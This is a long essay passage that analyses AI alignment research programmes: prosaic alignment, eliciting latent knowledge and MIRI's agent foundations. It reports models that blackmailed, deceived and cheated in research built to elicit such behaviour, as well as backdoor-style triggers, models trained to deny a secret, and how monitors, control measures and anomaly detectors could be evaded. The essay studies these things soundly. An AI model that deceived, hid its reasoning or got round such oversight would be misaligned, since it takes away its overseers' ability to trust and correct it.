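To judge a party plan, for example, the person might ask one copy whether the budget adds up, another whether the venue is free and a third whether every guest can eat the food. The new model learns to give the combined verdict directly. In the next round, the person can assign each copy a question as hard as the whole plan was. If *H* is the person, *A* the step that combines the person with copies of the model, and *D* the training step, then

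$$X_{n+1} = D(A(H, X_n))$$

Imitating a driver fails to scale because the driver never improves. Here the model also learns by imitation, but its target improves with every round.

The proposal came with an argument by induction. It assumes that the first model is safe, that a person working with copies of a safe model makes a safe system, and that training a model to imitate a safe system produces a safe model. If so, every later model is safe, however capable it becomes. All three premises are open to question, but researchers can examine them before anyone builds the later models.

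The third premise attracted the most serious criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, complained that Christiano reasons as if training for a behaviour produces that behaviour. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a system that mostly conforms but has many odd deviations, and copies of such a system may combine into something much stranger. Small faults matter a great deal in an induction. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance of preserving it through 50 rounds would be about 60%.

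In amplification, the judge is supposed to improve along with the system. This gave researchers an argument, though one that might have failed, about systems that nobody had yet built. They gave up that argument when they relied on preference training alone, because the system then improves while its human judges stay as they are, and there is no reason to expect the method to work once people can no longer judge the output.

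Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argued in 2026 that the engineering separated from the theory almost immediately. Christiano had defended amplification on the grounds that imitation is safe, but Ngo points out that the papers applying these ideas to language models all added reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it performed better. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on overseeing stronger systems, and says neither made much progress.

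### From human judges to AI judges

Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, proposed debate at about the same time. The human judge relies on two AI systems to point out each other's mistakes. Debate adds the empirical claim that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. In the proposal's mathematical analogy, a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking can verify answers to problems in the class NP. With help from two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. Actual debaters and judges are not perfect, so the result gives a reason to try debate but does not prove that it works. Ngo thinks debate is the only proposal of its kind with substantive theoretical results, but has not seen a significant insight in them.

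A third proposal, from Jan Leike, was to train AI systems on human preferences and use them to help people judge the next systems. Like amplification and debate, it left the final judgment to a person and gave some reason to expect that the person could still judge systems as they became more capable.

In 2022 Anthropic began using a model instead of people to make many of the comparisons in preference training, guided by written principles that the company calls a constitution. The training steps hardly changed, but the company now assumed that a model already understands words such as "harmless" well enough to apply them. Ngo argues that Anthropic has since handed so much checking to AI systems that it cannot reliably tell whether its models deceive it. A commenter disagreed, noting that the company had documented an internal signal of concealed or deceptive actions while a model was writing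 an exploit. That example shows that Anthropic can detect some cases, but not that it can do so reliably.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, which began in 2023, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements, without trying to improve those judgements, and then compare the strong model's answers with the correct ones. In the best-known experiment, GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor instead of just copying its mistakes, though less well than it would have done with correct labels. Researchers hope that people could supervise superhuman systems in the same way. However, unlike the experimenters, those people often would not know the correct answers.

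Other methods depend on the limits of the system. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of bad intentions. In AI control, developers surround a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic recommends both methods but warns that models may systematically misrepresent their reasoning. It also says that control is appropriate for systems that are not capable enough to get round the safeguards. Taylor considered reliance on such limits unsatisfactory in the long term. The aim has also changed, since control limits the harm a system can do whether or not it is aligned.

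Leike has also argued for many years that AI systems should eventually do alignment research themselves, and Ngo reports that Anthropic has recently pushed hard in this direction. Automated research resembles amplification in that both use today's systems to help people align tomorrow's. But amplification is a fixed procedure that critics can examine now, whereas automated researchers would have to discover the procedure. A plan that relies on their discoveries fails Arbital's test, which excludes plans that depend on insights nobody yet has.

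### Solved problems and troubles

Prosaic alignment has most clearly solved the problem of getting models to follow instructions. In Laudan's terms, this is an empirical problem, and preference training solved it well enough for millions of people to use the resulting models.

In 2019 prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating whether anyone could get AI systems to understand human values. Models trained on huge quantities of human text now seem to understand them fairly well, though this came mostly from a general change in how developers build AI. The agenda's prospects improved because one of its claims was partly wrong, namely Christiano's expectation that developers would learn little about alignment by building more advanced systems.

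A model may also understand values without acting on them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that models have blackmailed, deceived and cheated in research designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. Christiano had warned that a reinforcement learner might deceive or threaten its user to get more reward, and these results show that models can behave in such ways when provoked.

By Laudan's definition, such behaviour is not an anomaly, because no rival agenda has shown how to prevent it in systems of this kind. The problem of overseeing systems smarter than people is not an anomaly either, for the same reason. The agenda's largest unsolved problem therefore does not lower its problem-solving effectiveness under Laudan's formula. That seems too generous. It is better to treat this as a conceptual problem, because people who say that current methods will suffice for superhuman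 systems have no well-supported account of why.

### Whether current methods are enough

Some researchers think they are enough. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate.

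Garriga-Alonso argues mainly that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. Researchers also deliberately produce misaligned models in the laboratory to test remedies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that even basic methods of using AI to oversee AI have worked better than he expected.

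The other side accepts most of this evidence. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and Greenblatt expects a lot to break once models are far beyond human ability. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Russell believes safe AI is possible. But he thinks companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation.

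The two sides disagree mainly about how much we can infer about stronger systems from success with weaker ones. Smooth progress helps by giving researchers many attempts, rather than requiring them to succeed the first time. But they can learn only from failures they recognise, and superhuman systems might fail in ways people cannot recognise. Amodei thinks problems are particularly likely once systems become more powerful than humans, because the systems will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do.

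### Pragmatism and pessimization

Ngo objects to counting work as progress merely because it solves a problem with current models. He argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to use the word "alignment" for much work that mainly made AI systems more capable. He calls this approach "pragmatic alignment". Its supporters justified each step by its expected effects, arguing, for instance, that better safety research needed more capable models, and they rarely criticised anyone who misused such arguments. Ngo thinks the result was "pessimization", his word for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

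Ngo's main example is preference training. People who worried about catastrophic risks helped to develop it at all three companies, and it made language models much easier to use. ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo blames this pattern partly on the attractions of money, status and important-looking work.

Christiano had already argued, in a retrospective on preference training, that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against him, but Barnes's caveat about that comparison weakens the point. Other critics noted that many of the people Ngo describes thought speeding up AI could be justified if the benefits outweighed the harm. Ngo would therefore have to estimate that harm to show that they failed by their own standards. He considers such estimates too unreliable and bases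 his case on whether people's actions matched their stated plans.

His argument is strongest against the claim that this work advanced alignment more than capabilities, and weaker as a case that the work was harmful overall. It also reveals a gap in Laudan's measure. Preference training solved the problem of following instructions, but it may also have shortened the time available to solve the problem of superhuman oversight. Laudan's formula counts the solved problem but has no term for any lost time.

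### Was the demand for a scaling argument dropped?

By about 2018, the requirement that a method come with an argument that it scales was part of the core of Christiano's version of the agenda. The best evidence is that he and his colleagues did not regard preference training as sufficient, although it worked, and designed amplification and debate to fill the gap. Core commitments can be about method, so this is consistent with Christiano's remark that scalability was a strategy and not a prediction. But there is no sign that everyone working on current systems shared the commitment, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described practical problems that gave people a reason to do such work without it.

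Researchers who still treat the missing argument as an unsolved problem have postponed the demand rather than dropped it. Leike and Hubinger are among them. Anthropic still lists scalable oversight as a research area and defines it as oversight that continues to work for smarter-than-human systems. One approach it recommends is recursive oversight, in which people use AI assistants trained on an imperfect reward *R* to construct a better reward *R′*, then *R″*, and so on. This is recognisably the idea behind amplification.

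Garriga-Alonso seems to have dropped it. If developers can keep correcting their systems, they do not need to know in advance that a method will work. Leike defends current practice on similar grounds, saying that Anthropic can evolve its safeguards incrementally along with its models. Christiano's original standard excluded techniques that need continuous innovation to keep pace with AI. An incremental approach could still meet that standard if someone showed that the extra work for each new generation would stay small, but neither man is reported to have shown this.

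Some positions fall in between. In a later discussion, Christiano defended looking for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic, and testing their assumptions beforehand. Another researcher, defending monitoring and control, wrote that such work could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team sketched a plan that proceeds by generations of AI systems, where one condition at each stage is that the current system does not take over. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to work until it failed. The plan has the same structure as Christiano's induction, but developers would check the crucial step on each generation instead of arguing for it beforehand.

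### One tradition or a replaced programme

The dated commitments changed as follows.

| Commitment | 2016 | About 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | AI systems that do what people want | The same | The same, and also limiting the harm from systems that may not |
| World: how developers build advanced AI | Existing techniques, probably reinforcement learning | Existing techniques, including models that imitate people | Training on human text, followed by reinforcement learning |
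| World: chance to correct mistakes | Uncertain, and poor if progress is rapid | Better, since Christiano expects gradual progress | Good, according to optimists, at least up to human level |
| Method: grounds for trusting a technique | An argument that it scales | An argument by induction, or from debate | Tests on each generation, with scaling as a separate research problem |

There is a good case that prosaic alignment has remained the same research tradition through these changes, and that its researchers changed their standard of evidence after learning more about how AI develops. The central bet, that advanced AI would come from techniques like the existing ones, has survived and looks much better now than it did in 2016. Researchers still rely on the 2017 method, though they have changed who does the judging. Christiano had pointed out, before anyone built the systems, that users cannot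 evaluate a learner more competent than themselves, and replacing human judges with AI judges answered that difficulty. The turn to incremental work also has a source within the agenda, because Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would advance gradually.

The case for replacement starts with the purpose of preference training, which researchers accepted as a step towards a method that would work on systems whose behaviour humans cannot judge. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Without the demand for an argument that a method will scale, the only reason to prefer amplification to the reward button is that it might perform better. The newer work also accepts methods that the old standard excluded, such as control. By Lakatos's rule, the programme of 2018 ended when its members gave up that demand, and a different programme replaced it under the same name, with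 its most useful technique.

Both cases wrongly treat the researchers of 2026 as one group. Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time of his interview with Filan (2021). The centre took up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he continued to look for methods that would work in the worst case. Some researchers at AI companies still work on scalable oversight while relying on other methods for current models. Others no longer think that the problem needs a solution in advance. The 2016 and 2018 agendas are similar enough to be judged on one record, but prosaic alignment has branched since then.

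The 2017 preference-training result belongs to every branch. InstructGPT's success and the misbehaviour found in later models belong mainly to the branch that builds and corrects successive models. InstructGPT's success does not show that the older search for a scaling argument was making progress. It is still unclear whether company researchers who have postponed the demand for such an argument form a separate branch from those who have dropped it, because both groups can use the same methods for now. They would have to act differently once a company had a clearly superhuman model and no argument that its oversight still worked. Researchers who had only postponed the demand would then have a reason to oppose deploying the model, even if it had passed every test.

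## Eliciting latent knowledge since 2021

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) focused Christiano's search for worst-case methods on a single problem, and two groups of researchers have pursued it since. The Alignment Research Center's staff turned to mathematics, and in 2026 they mostly describe their work in other terms. Other researchers kept the name and ran experiments on language models.

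### The guarded diamond

The example is a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and of machinery for stopping thieves. The plans that would defeat a sophisticated robber are too complicated for people to follow, so an AI system chooses them:

1. A predictor, which is a trained network, receives the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
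2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video and carries them out.

Some plans pass this test without protecting the diamond, for example by swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its computation must include the information that the footage will be misleading.

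Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information so that people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. They accept that extra cameras would help but don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find a way round each new camera, and its owners would be installing cameras to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The obvious method is to attach a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answers, then use it where people do not know them. But two very different reporters would do well in training. Here *a* stands for the actions, *z* for the predictor's internal state, *v* for the predicted video and *q* for a question.

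- The direct translator computes *T(q, z)*. It finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator computes *H(q, a, v)*. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

In training, the honest reporter and the human simulator agree on every question, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. The two disagree only when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people need the reporter.

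### Builder and breaker

The researchers test solutions by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a possible case in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter, and the builder may object that the description is inconsistent. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. A counterexample counts if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. The breaker need not show that such a model is likely.

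In one round, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

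The breaker replies with a better simulator that imitates a person who checks all 100 flaws. The simulator finds flaw 9 and scores perfectly. But suppose the AI later corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The breaker then wins, because the simulated person cannot discover this however carefully they look, and so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

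The builder can then give the operator AI assistants trained by debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. But the predictor may have learned a fact in training with less computation than any assistant would need to discover it and explain it to people. Extra computation might let the assistants catch up, but Christiano and colleagues also require a solution to use only slightly more than training the unaligned system would. They therefore regard ELK as a problem that would remain even if Christiano's earlier proposals succeeded.

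The game lets a few people reject many ideas quickly without building anything. The Alignment Research Center concedes on its home page that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A strategy could fail in a conceivable case and still work on every system anyone ever builds. Christiano and colleagues kept the strict standard because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could break down with little warning soon after AI becomes superhuman. They also hoped that simplified worst cases would be easier to solve than messy real ones. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

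### What the prize bought

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role. Under the terms in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy could win $5,000 to $50,000 if it handled every counterexample described so far. The centre's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, out of 25 who had sent in 30 proposals. The final count, in the centre's *ELK prize results*, was 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, at a cost of $274,000.

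None of the winning proposals solved the problem. They won prizes because the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat them, and the centre's researchers found one for each main family of proposals.

Sam Marks, for example, won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to put a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each one after that, until the tenth screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. So one could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little.

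The breaker replies that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but completely changes its meaning, so an honest translation would also have many jumps.

Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI system. The two systems could then pass information in a code, for instance through made-up answers about the dark side of the moon, which no observation would contradict.

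The centre found that most submissions explored approaches its researchers had also considered. This overlap is only weak evidence that the researchers had already covered the promising ideas, because the entrants had a document listing strategies and counterexamples to start from.

### Looking for the normal reason

By the end of 2022 the centre was working almost entirely on one approach, which its researchers had already considered their best candidate in 2021. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes it in roughly three steps:

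1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own workings, for why it predicts a steady image in those cases. It might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. In a new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the image.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The old explanation for the steady image no longer holds, so the system flags the case as an anomaly. This approach doesn't require anyone to define tampering or train a reporter to answer questions.

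The trusted cases may include a little undetected tampering, so the proposal sets a margin ε larger than tampering's probable share of them. Any selection of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the full set of good reasons, and the system trusts a new case only if every such selection explains it. Suppose ε is 1%, and the diamond looks safe in 60% of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 39.9% because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering. A selection that leaves out tampering still covers 99.9%, so the system flags a new case that only tampering explains. A selection that leaves out the lock covers at most 60.1%, so every selection that reaches 99% includes the lock, and the system trusts a new case that the lock explains. But the system would also flag a new case explained only by a harmless reason that accounted for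 0.5% of the trusted cases.

New but legitimate behaviour is a worse problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, the system may flag a clever defence against the first robber. Christiano suggested tracing two sensors back to their earliest shared cause, which should be the diamond, but the centre put most of this work aside until it had a better account of explanation. A former researcher there also objected that a model that only pretends to be aligned seeks power both when it behaves well and when it turns on its developers, so in one sense it does both for the same reason.

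These difficulties come from the lack of a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove that the weights of a complex predictor make diamonds stay where they are, so the Alignment Research Center turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by presuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection. The centre called formalising this presumption central to its approach to ELK. In 2023 Xu discussed with Filan how this might give a mathematical definition of an anomaly. One version, described in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, looks for simple features of a model's activations, such as the product of three activations, that explain why the model does well on trusted data. If the same features cannot explain a high reward on a new input, the method flags the input.

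### From anomalies to estimates

In 2024 the centre began publishing on a second use for such explanations, estimating the probability of very rare model behaviours. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sample today's inputs will not catch it. Even if a failure occurs at random once in a billion inputs, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Hilton's team used transformers with one to four layers, tiny by current standards, to try methods that examine a model's internals.

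Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) presents anomaly detection and estimating the probability of rare outputs as uses of the same heuristic explanations. An anomaly detector could address the original problem by revealing that the camera is showing a false picture. An estimator, however, gives the probability of an output that someone has already defined as catastrophic, so if that definition relies on what the camera shows, the original problem remains.

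In 2025 the goal became more specific. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift towards predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The underlying conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network architecture there is an estimator that works from the weights and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that kind. The new goal gives researchers something to measure, whereas a visitor, in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), found that ELK made philosophical sense but could not see what experiments to run on current models.

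*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with a question about whole numbers. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 100 numbers and find that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling assumes that unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of 20/100, or 0.2. The other estimator starts by presuming that the scores are independent and average zero, so the same results move its estimate to only 20/2³⁰, about 0.00000002. If that presumption is wrong, someone should be able to explain why, and the explanation would improve the estimator. The centre wants the same caution with AI, because a model may behave well only on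 the inputs that people check.

The staff member hopes to use such estimators as follows:

1. Watch a model's training and record structure as it enters the weights.
2. Give this information to the estimator as advice.
3. Estimate the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

Anomaly detection is an optional addition to this plan, and the centre has mostly set it aside for now. The staff member writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The hacked cameras appear only in the footnotes, as a reason why anomaly detection would be valuable if it worked. The centre has also spent very little time recently on what the model should be aligned to, so its main effort is not directed at the part of the problem that the diamond was meant to illustrate.

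Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and presents the centre's work as the best single backup plan. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

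### Experiments on models that know better

Other researchers took up the more immediate question of how to find out what a present-day language model knows when its output is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, credits Christiano and the centre with identifying the problem and notes that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

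The first results are now history, because they come from models far weaker than today's. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's activations without using human labels. It turns each question into two statements, *x⁺* with the answer "yes" and *x⁻* with the answer "no". A probe, which is a simple function of the activations, gives each statement a probability *p* of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

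$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. On the datasets Burns and colleagues tried, the probe's answers were on average somewhat more accurate than the model's own.

Since nobody labels the data, training does not directly reward the probe for copying human mistakes. But a human simulator would also get a low loss, because a person who firmly believes the diamond is safe also firmly disbelieves that it is missing. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered a related penalty for inconsistent answers and gave the counterexample of a bad reporter that learns to look consistent.

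Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues generalised the objection in 2023. They proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. They also showed this happening in practice. When they randomly added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, the probe could learn which word was there. When the prompt included a fictional character's opinion, the probe could learn the opinion. In the second case, the probe resembles the human simulator because it tracks what somebody believes.

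In the builder's game, Farquhar's proof alone would have ruled out the method. Experimenters can instead measure how often a probe finds the truth in practice. Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, who stands in for the human fooled by the camera. The probes often recovered the correct answer while the model was giving Bob's. This closely reproduces the structure of ELK, except that the researchers knew all the answers and had built in the errors.

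*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applied the centre's idea to models of this kind. Detectors trained on easy, correctly labelled cases had to flag when a model had switched to its other behaviour. Some did this well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Like Carnot's theory of engines, the method was being used outside the line of work that produced it, though in this case its originators were putting it aside.

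Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. Writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue was among the most effective techniques, and it requires no access to the model's activations. The technique is useful for auditing current models, but its success is weak evidence that it would work on a model with a better-protected secret, because it may work only when training has taught the model to make its denial in its usual opening words.

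### What each line kept

| | ELK report, 2021 | The centre, 2026 | Experiments, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A reporter that honestly answers questions about what a predictor knows | A reliable estimate of how often a model will behave catastrophically | Recovery of facts that a model knows but does not state |
| World | A model may know things that people cannot check | The same, and a network's behaviour has explanations that researchers can find | Current models hold knowledge that probes or prompts can recover |
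| Method | Proposals and counterexamples on paper | Mathematics and tests on simple networks | Models with known errors or secrets |
| Standard | No plausible case of failure | Robustness in the worst case as the goal, average-case results on the way | Measured success on the chosen models |

The worst-case standard was a settled commitment by 2022. It appeared in a founding document, and the centre's researchers had since used it to turn down extra cameras and to reject or break 197 outside proposals.

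It is harder to say whether the centre still holds this position. Its home page, in a copy from June 2026, still refers readers to the ELK report for its agenda and methodology, and says that its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see any plausible story of how it eventually breaks down. The plan to watch a model's training also comes from worst-case reasoning. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from it except its inputs and outputs, and the researchers want a method that would work even if a model were scrambled this way.

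On the other hand, the matching sampling principle in its main form is about averages over random networks, and Christiano's second bet could also turn out false simply because of how trained networks happen to be. In 2021 he and his colleagues were not satisfied with extra cameras, partly because the cameras' success would be at best "an empirical contingency". They still seem to demand more than that of the finished product, but the demand no longer limits which ideas they may work on, since they are now pursuing a plan they think is more likely to fail than succeed.

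Each of the centre's changes answered a difficulty its researchers already recognised. They moved to explanations because every reporter failed in the game, and then to trying to beat sampling because they could not measure how good an explanation was. The estimators also developed from the heuristic arguments. By the identity questions, this is a core change within one tradition, although the aim is now far from getting honest answers.

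The experimenters took less from the centre. They rely on its statement of the problem and have tested its idea of anomaly detection, but few of their methods depend on the results of the builder's game. Most of their work never adopted the demand for worst-case solutions, so they did not abandon it in response to a difficulty. They did keep the reporter, which the centre's 2026 plan does not include. A probe that reads answers out of a model's activations is a simple version of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues proposed to train.

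The 2021 agenda has branched, and each branch has kept part of the core that the other abandoned or never adopted. No group appears to be pursuing the original combination of a reporter and a worst-case guarantee. By Lakatos's rule, the programme ended when those two parts separated. On Laudan's view, the centre's work can be the same tradition with a changed core, and the experiments are a branch that shares a short history with it. In either case, a probe that exposes Bob's errors does not support the centre's bet on explanations, and slow progress in anomaly detection does not count against probes.

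### Is the shared problem enough?

One could object that the two lines still belong together because both are attempts to find out what a model knows. Laudan holds that a research tradition exists to solve problems, and this problem is unusually well defined.

But the problem is not the same in both lines of research. In 2022 Christiano wrote that existing models do not pose hard instances of ELK, and recommended anomaly detection as a better subject for experiments. If he was right, the experimenters have been working on easy cases, and success on those may not help with the hard ones. They could correctly reply that a method has to work on easy cases before it can work on hard ones, but the centre's researchers had explained in advance why success on easy cases would not satisfy them.

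Grouping work by this problem would also include too much. Debate, amplification and installing extra cameras are all attempts to judge things that people cannot check unaided. By that standard, ELK would belong to prosaic alignment, where some descriptions of the field already place it, and so would anything else that helps people recognise that what they are shown is false. Christiano, who named prosaic alignment, however, now presents the centre's work as a fallback if "more prosaic methods" fail.

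In 2022 both lines of research expected to find a model's knowledge by looking inside it and reading off an answer, so they shared more than the problem. The centre has since turned to estimates, and some of the experimenters' best results come from prompts that don't require looking inside the model. If both changes continue, the two lines will share only the problem, and there will be no more reason to assign them to one tradition than there was for Krechevsky and Spence, who both studied how rats learn.

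## Agent foundations since 2014

The Alignment Research Center kept working on its agenda and changed most of it. MIRI, by contrast, stopped working on agent foundations in 2024, while researchers elsewhere continued with questions it had posed ten years earlier. The case therefore tests whether an agenda can continue after the organisation that wrote it stops working on it.

### The problems of 2014

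MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) grouped fourteen technical problems under six topics.

| Topic | Technical problems | What the topic asks |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | Naturalised induction, ontology identification | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find in its model the things its goals refer to? |
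| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals | What would happen if an agent took an action that its own program rules out? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities, logical priors | How confident should a reasoner be in a statement it has not yet proved or refuted? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection, the Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict? |
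| Error tolerance | Corrigibility, utility indifference, domesticity | What would make an agent accept correction from fallible programmers? |
| Value learning | Multi-level world models, ambiguity identification, operator modelling | How can an agent learn what people want from incomplete examples? |

Ontology identification is hard because an agent's model of the world may not contain the terms used to define its goal. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of making diamond, which they define as a certain arrangement of atoms. The agent's model may be a computer program with nothing labelled "atom". If the agent later learns quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that quite fits the old definition.

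Soares and Fallenstein explain the need for theory by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could, by describing chess as a tree of possible moves that it can search. No program can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for general intelligence.

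The agenda's core commitments were these:

- Aim: an agent smarter than people that reliably pursues beneficial goals, together with a theoretical understanding of why anyone should be confident that it will.
- World: such an agent will by default have reasons to acquire resources, deceive its operators and resist correction. Developers may manage to build one from heuristics they do not understand, but it is then unlikely to be aligned.
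- Method: state each problem formally, solve an idealised version, and design practical systems in the light of the solution.

In the forum discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader immediately objected to the method, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader reported that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded that their work might prove irrelevant, but they thought it wiser to take that risk than to try to produce all the theory at the last minute.

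MIRI later reissued the report as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the title that gave the agenda its name. The first version called it crucial "that the theory come first", while the reissue required this only of "certain theoretical insights". The change is small, because the first version already allowed that trusted early AI systems might do some of the work.

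### Logical induction

MIRI's clearest success was on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty that you can resolve by thinking for longer but not by observing the outside world. For example, you may know that a program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but be unsure of the output because you have not run it.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. If *A* implies *B*, the theory requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A*. In classical logic, every statement implies every true statement. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

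Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer a partial solution that treats probabilities as prices:

1. A deductive process, which one can picture as a community of mathematicians, publishes a growing list of proven statements.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.
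3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

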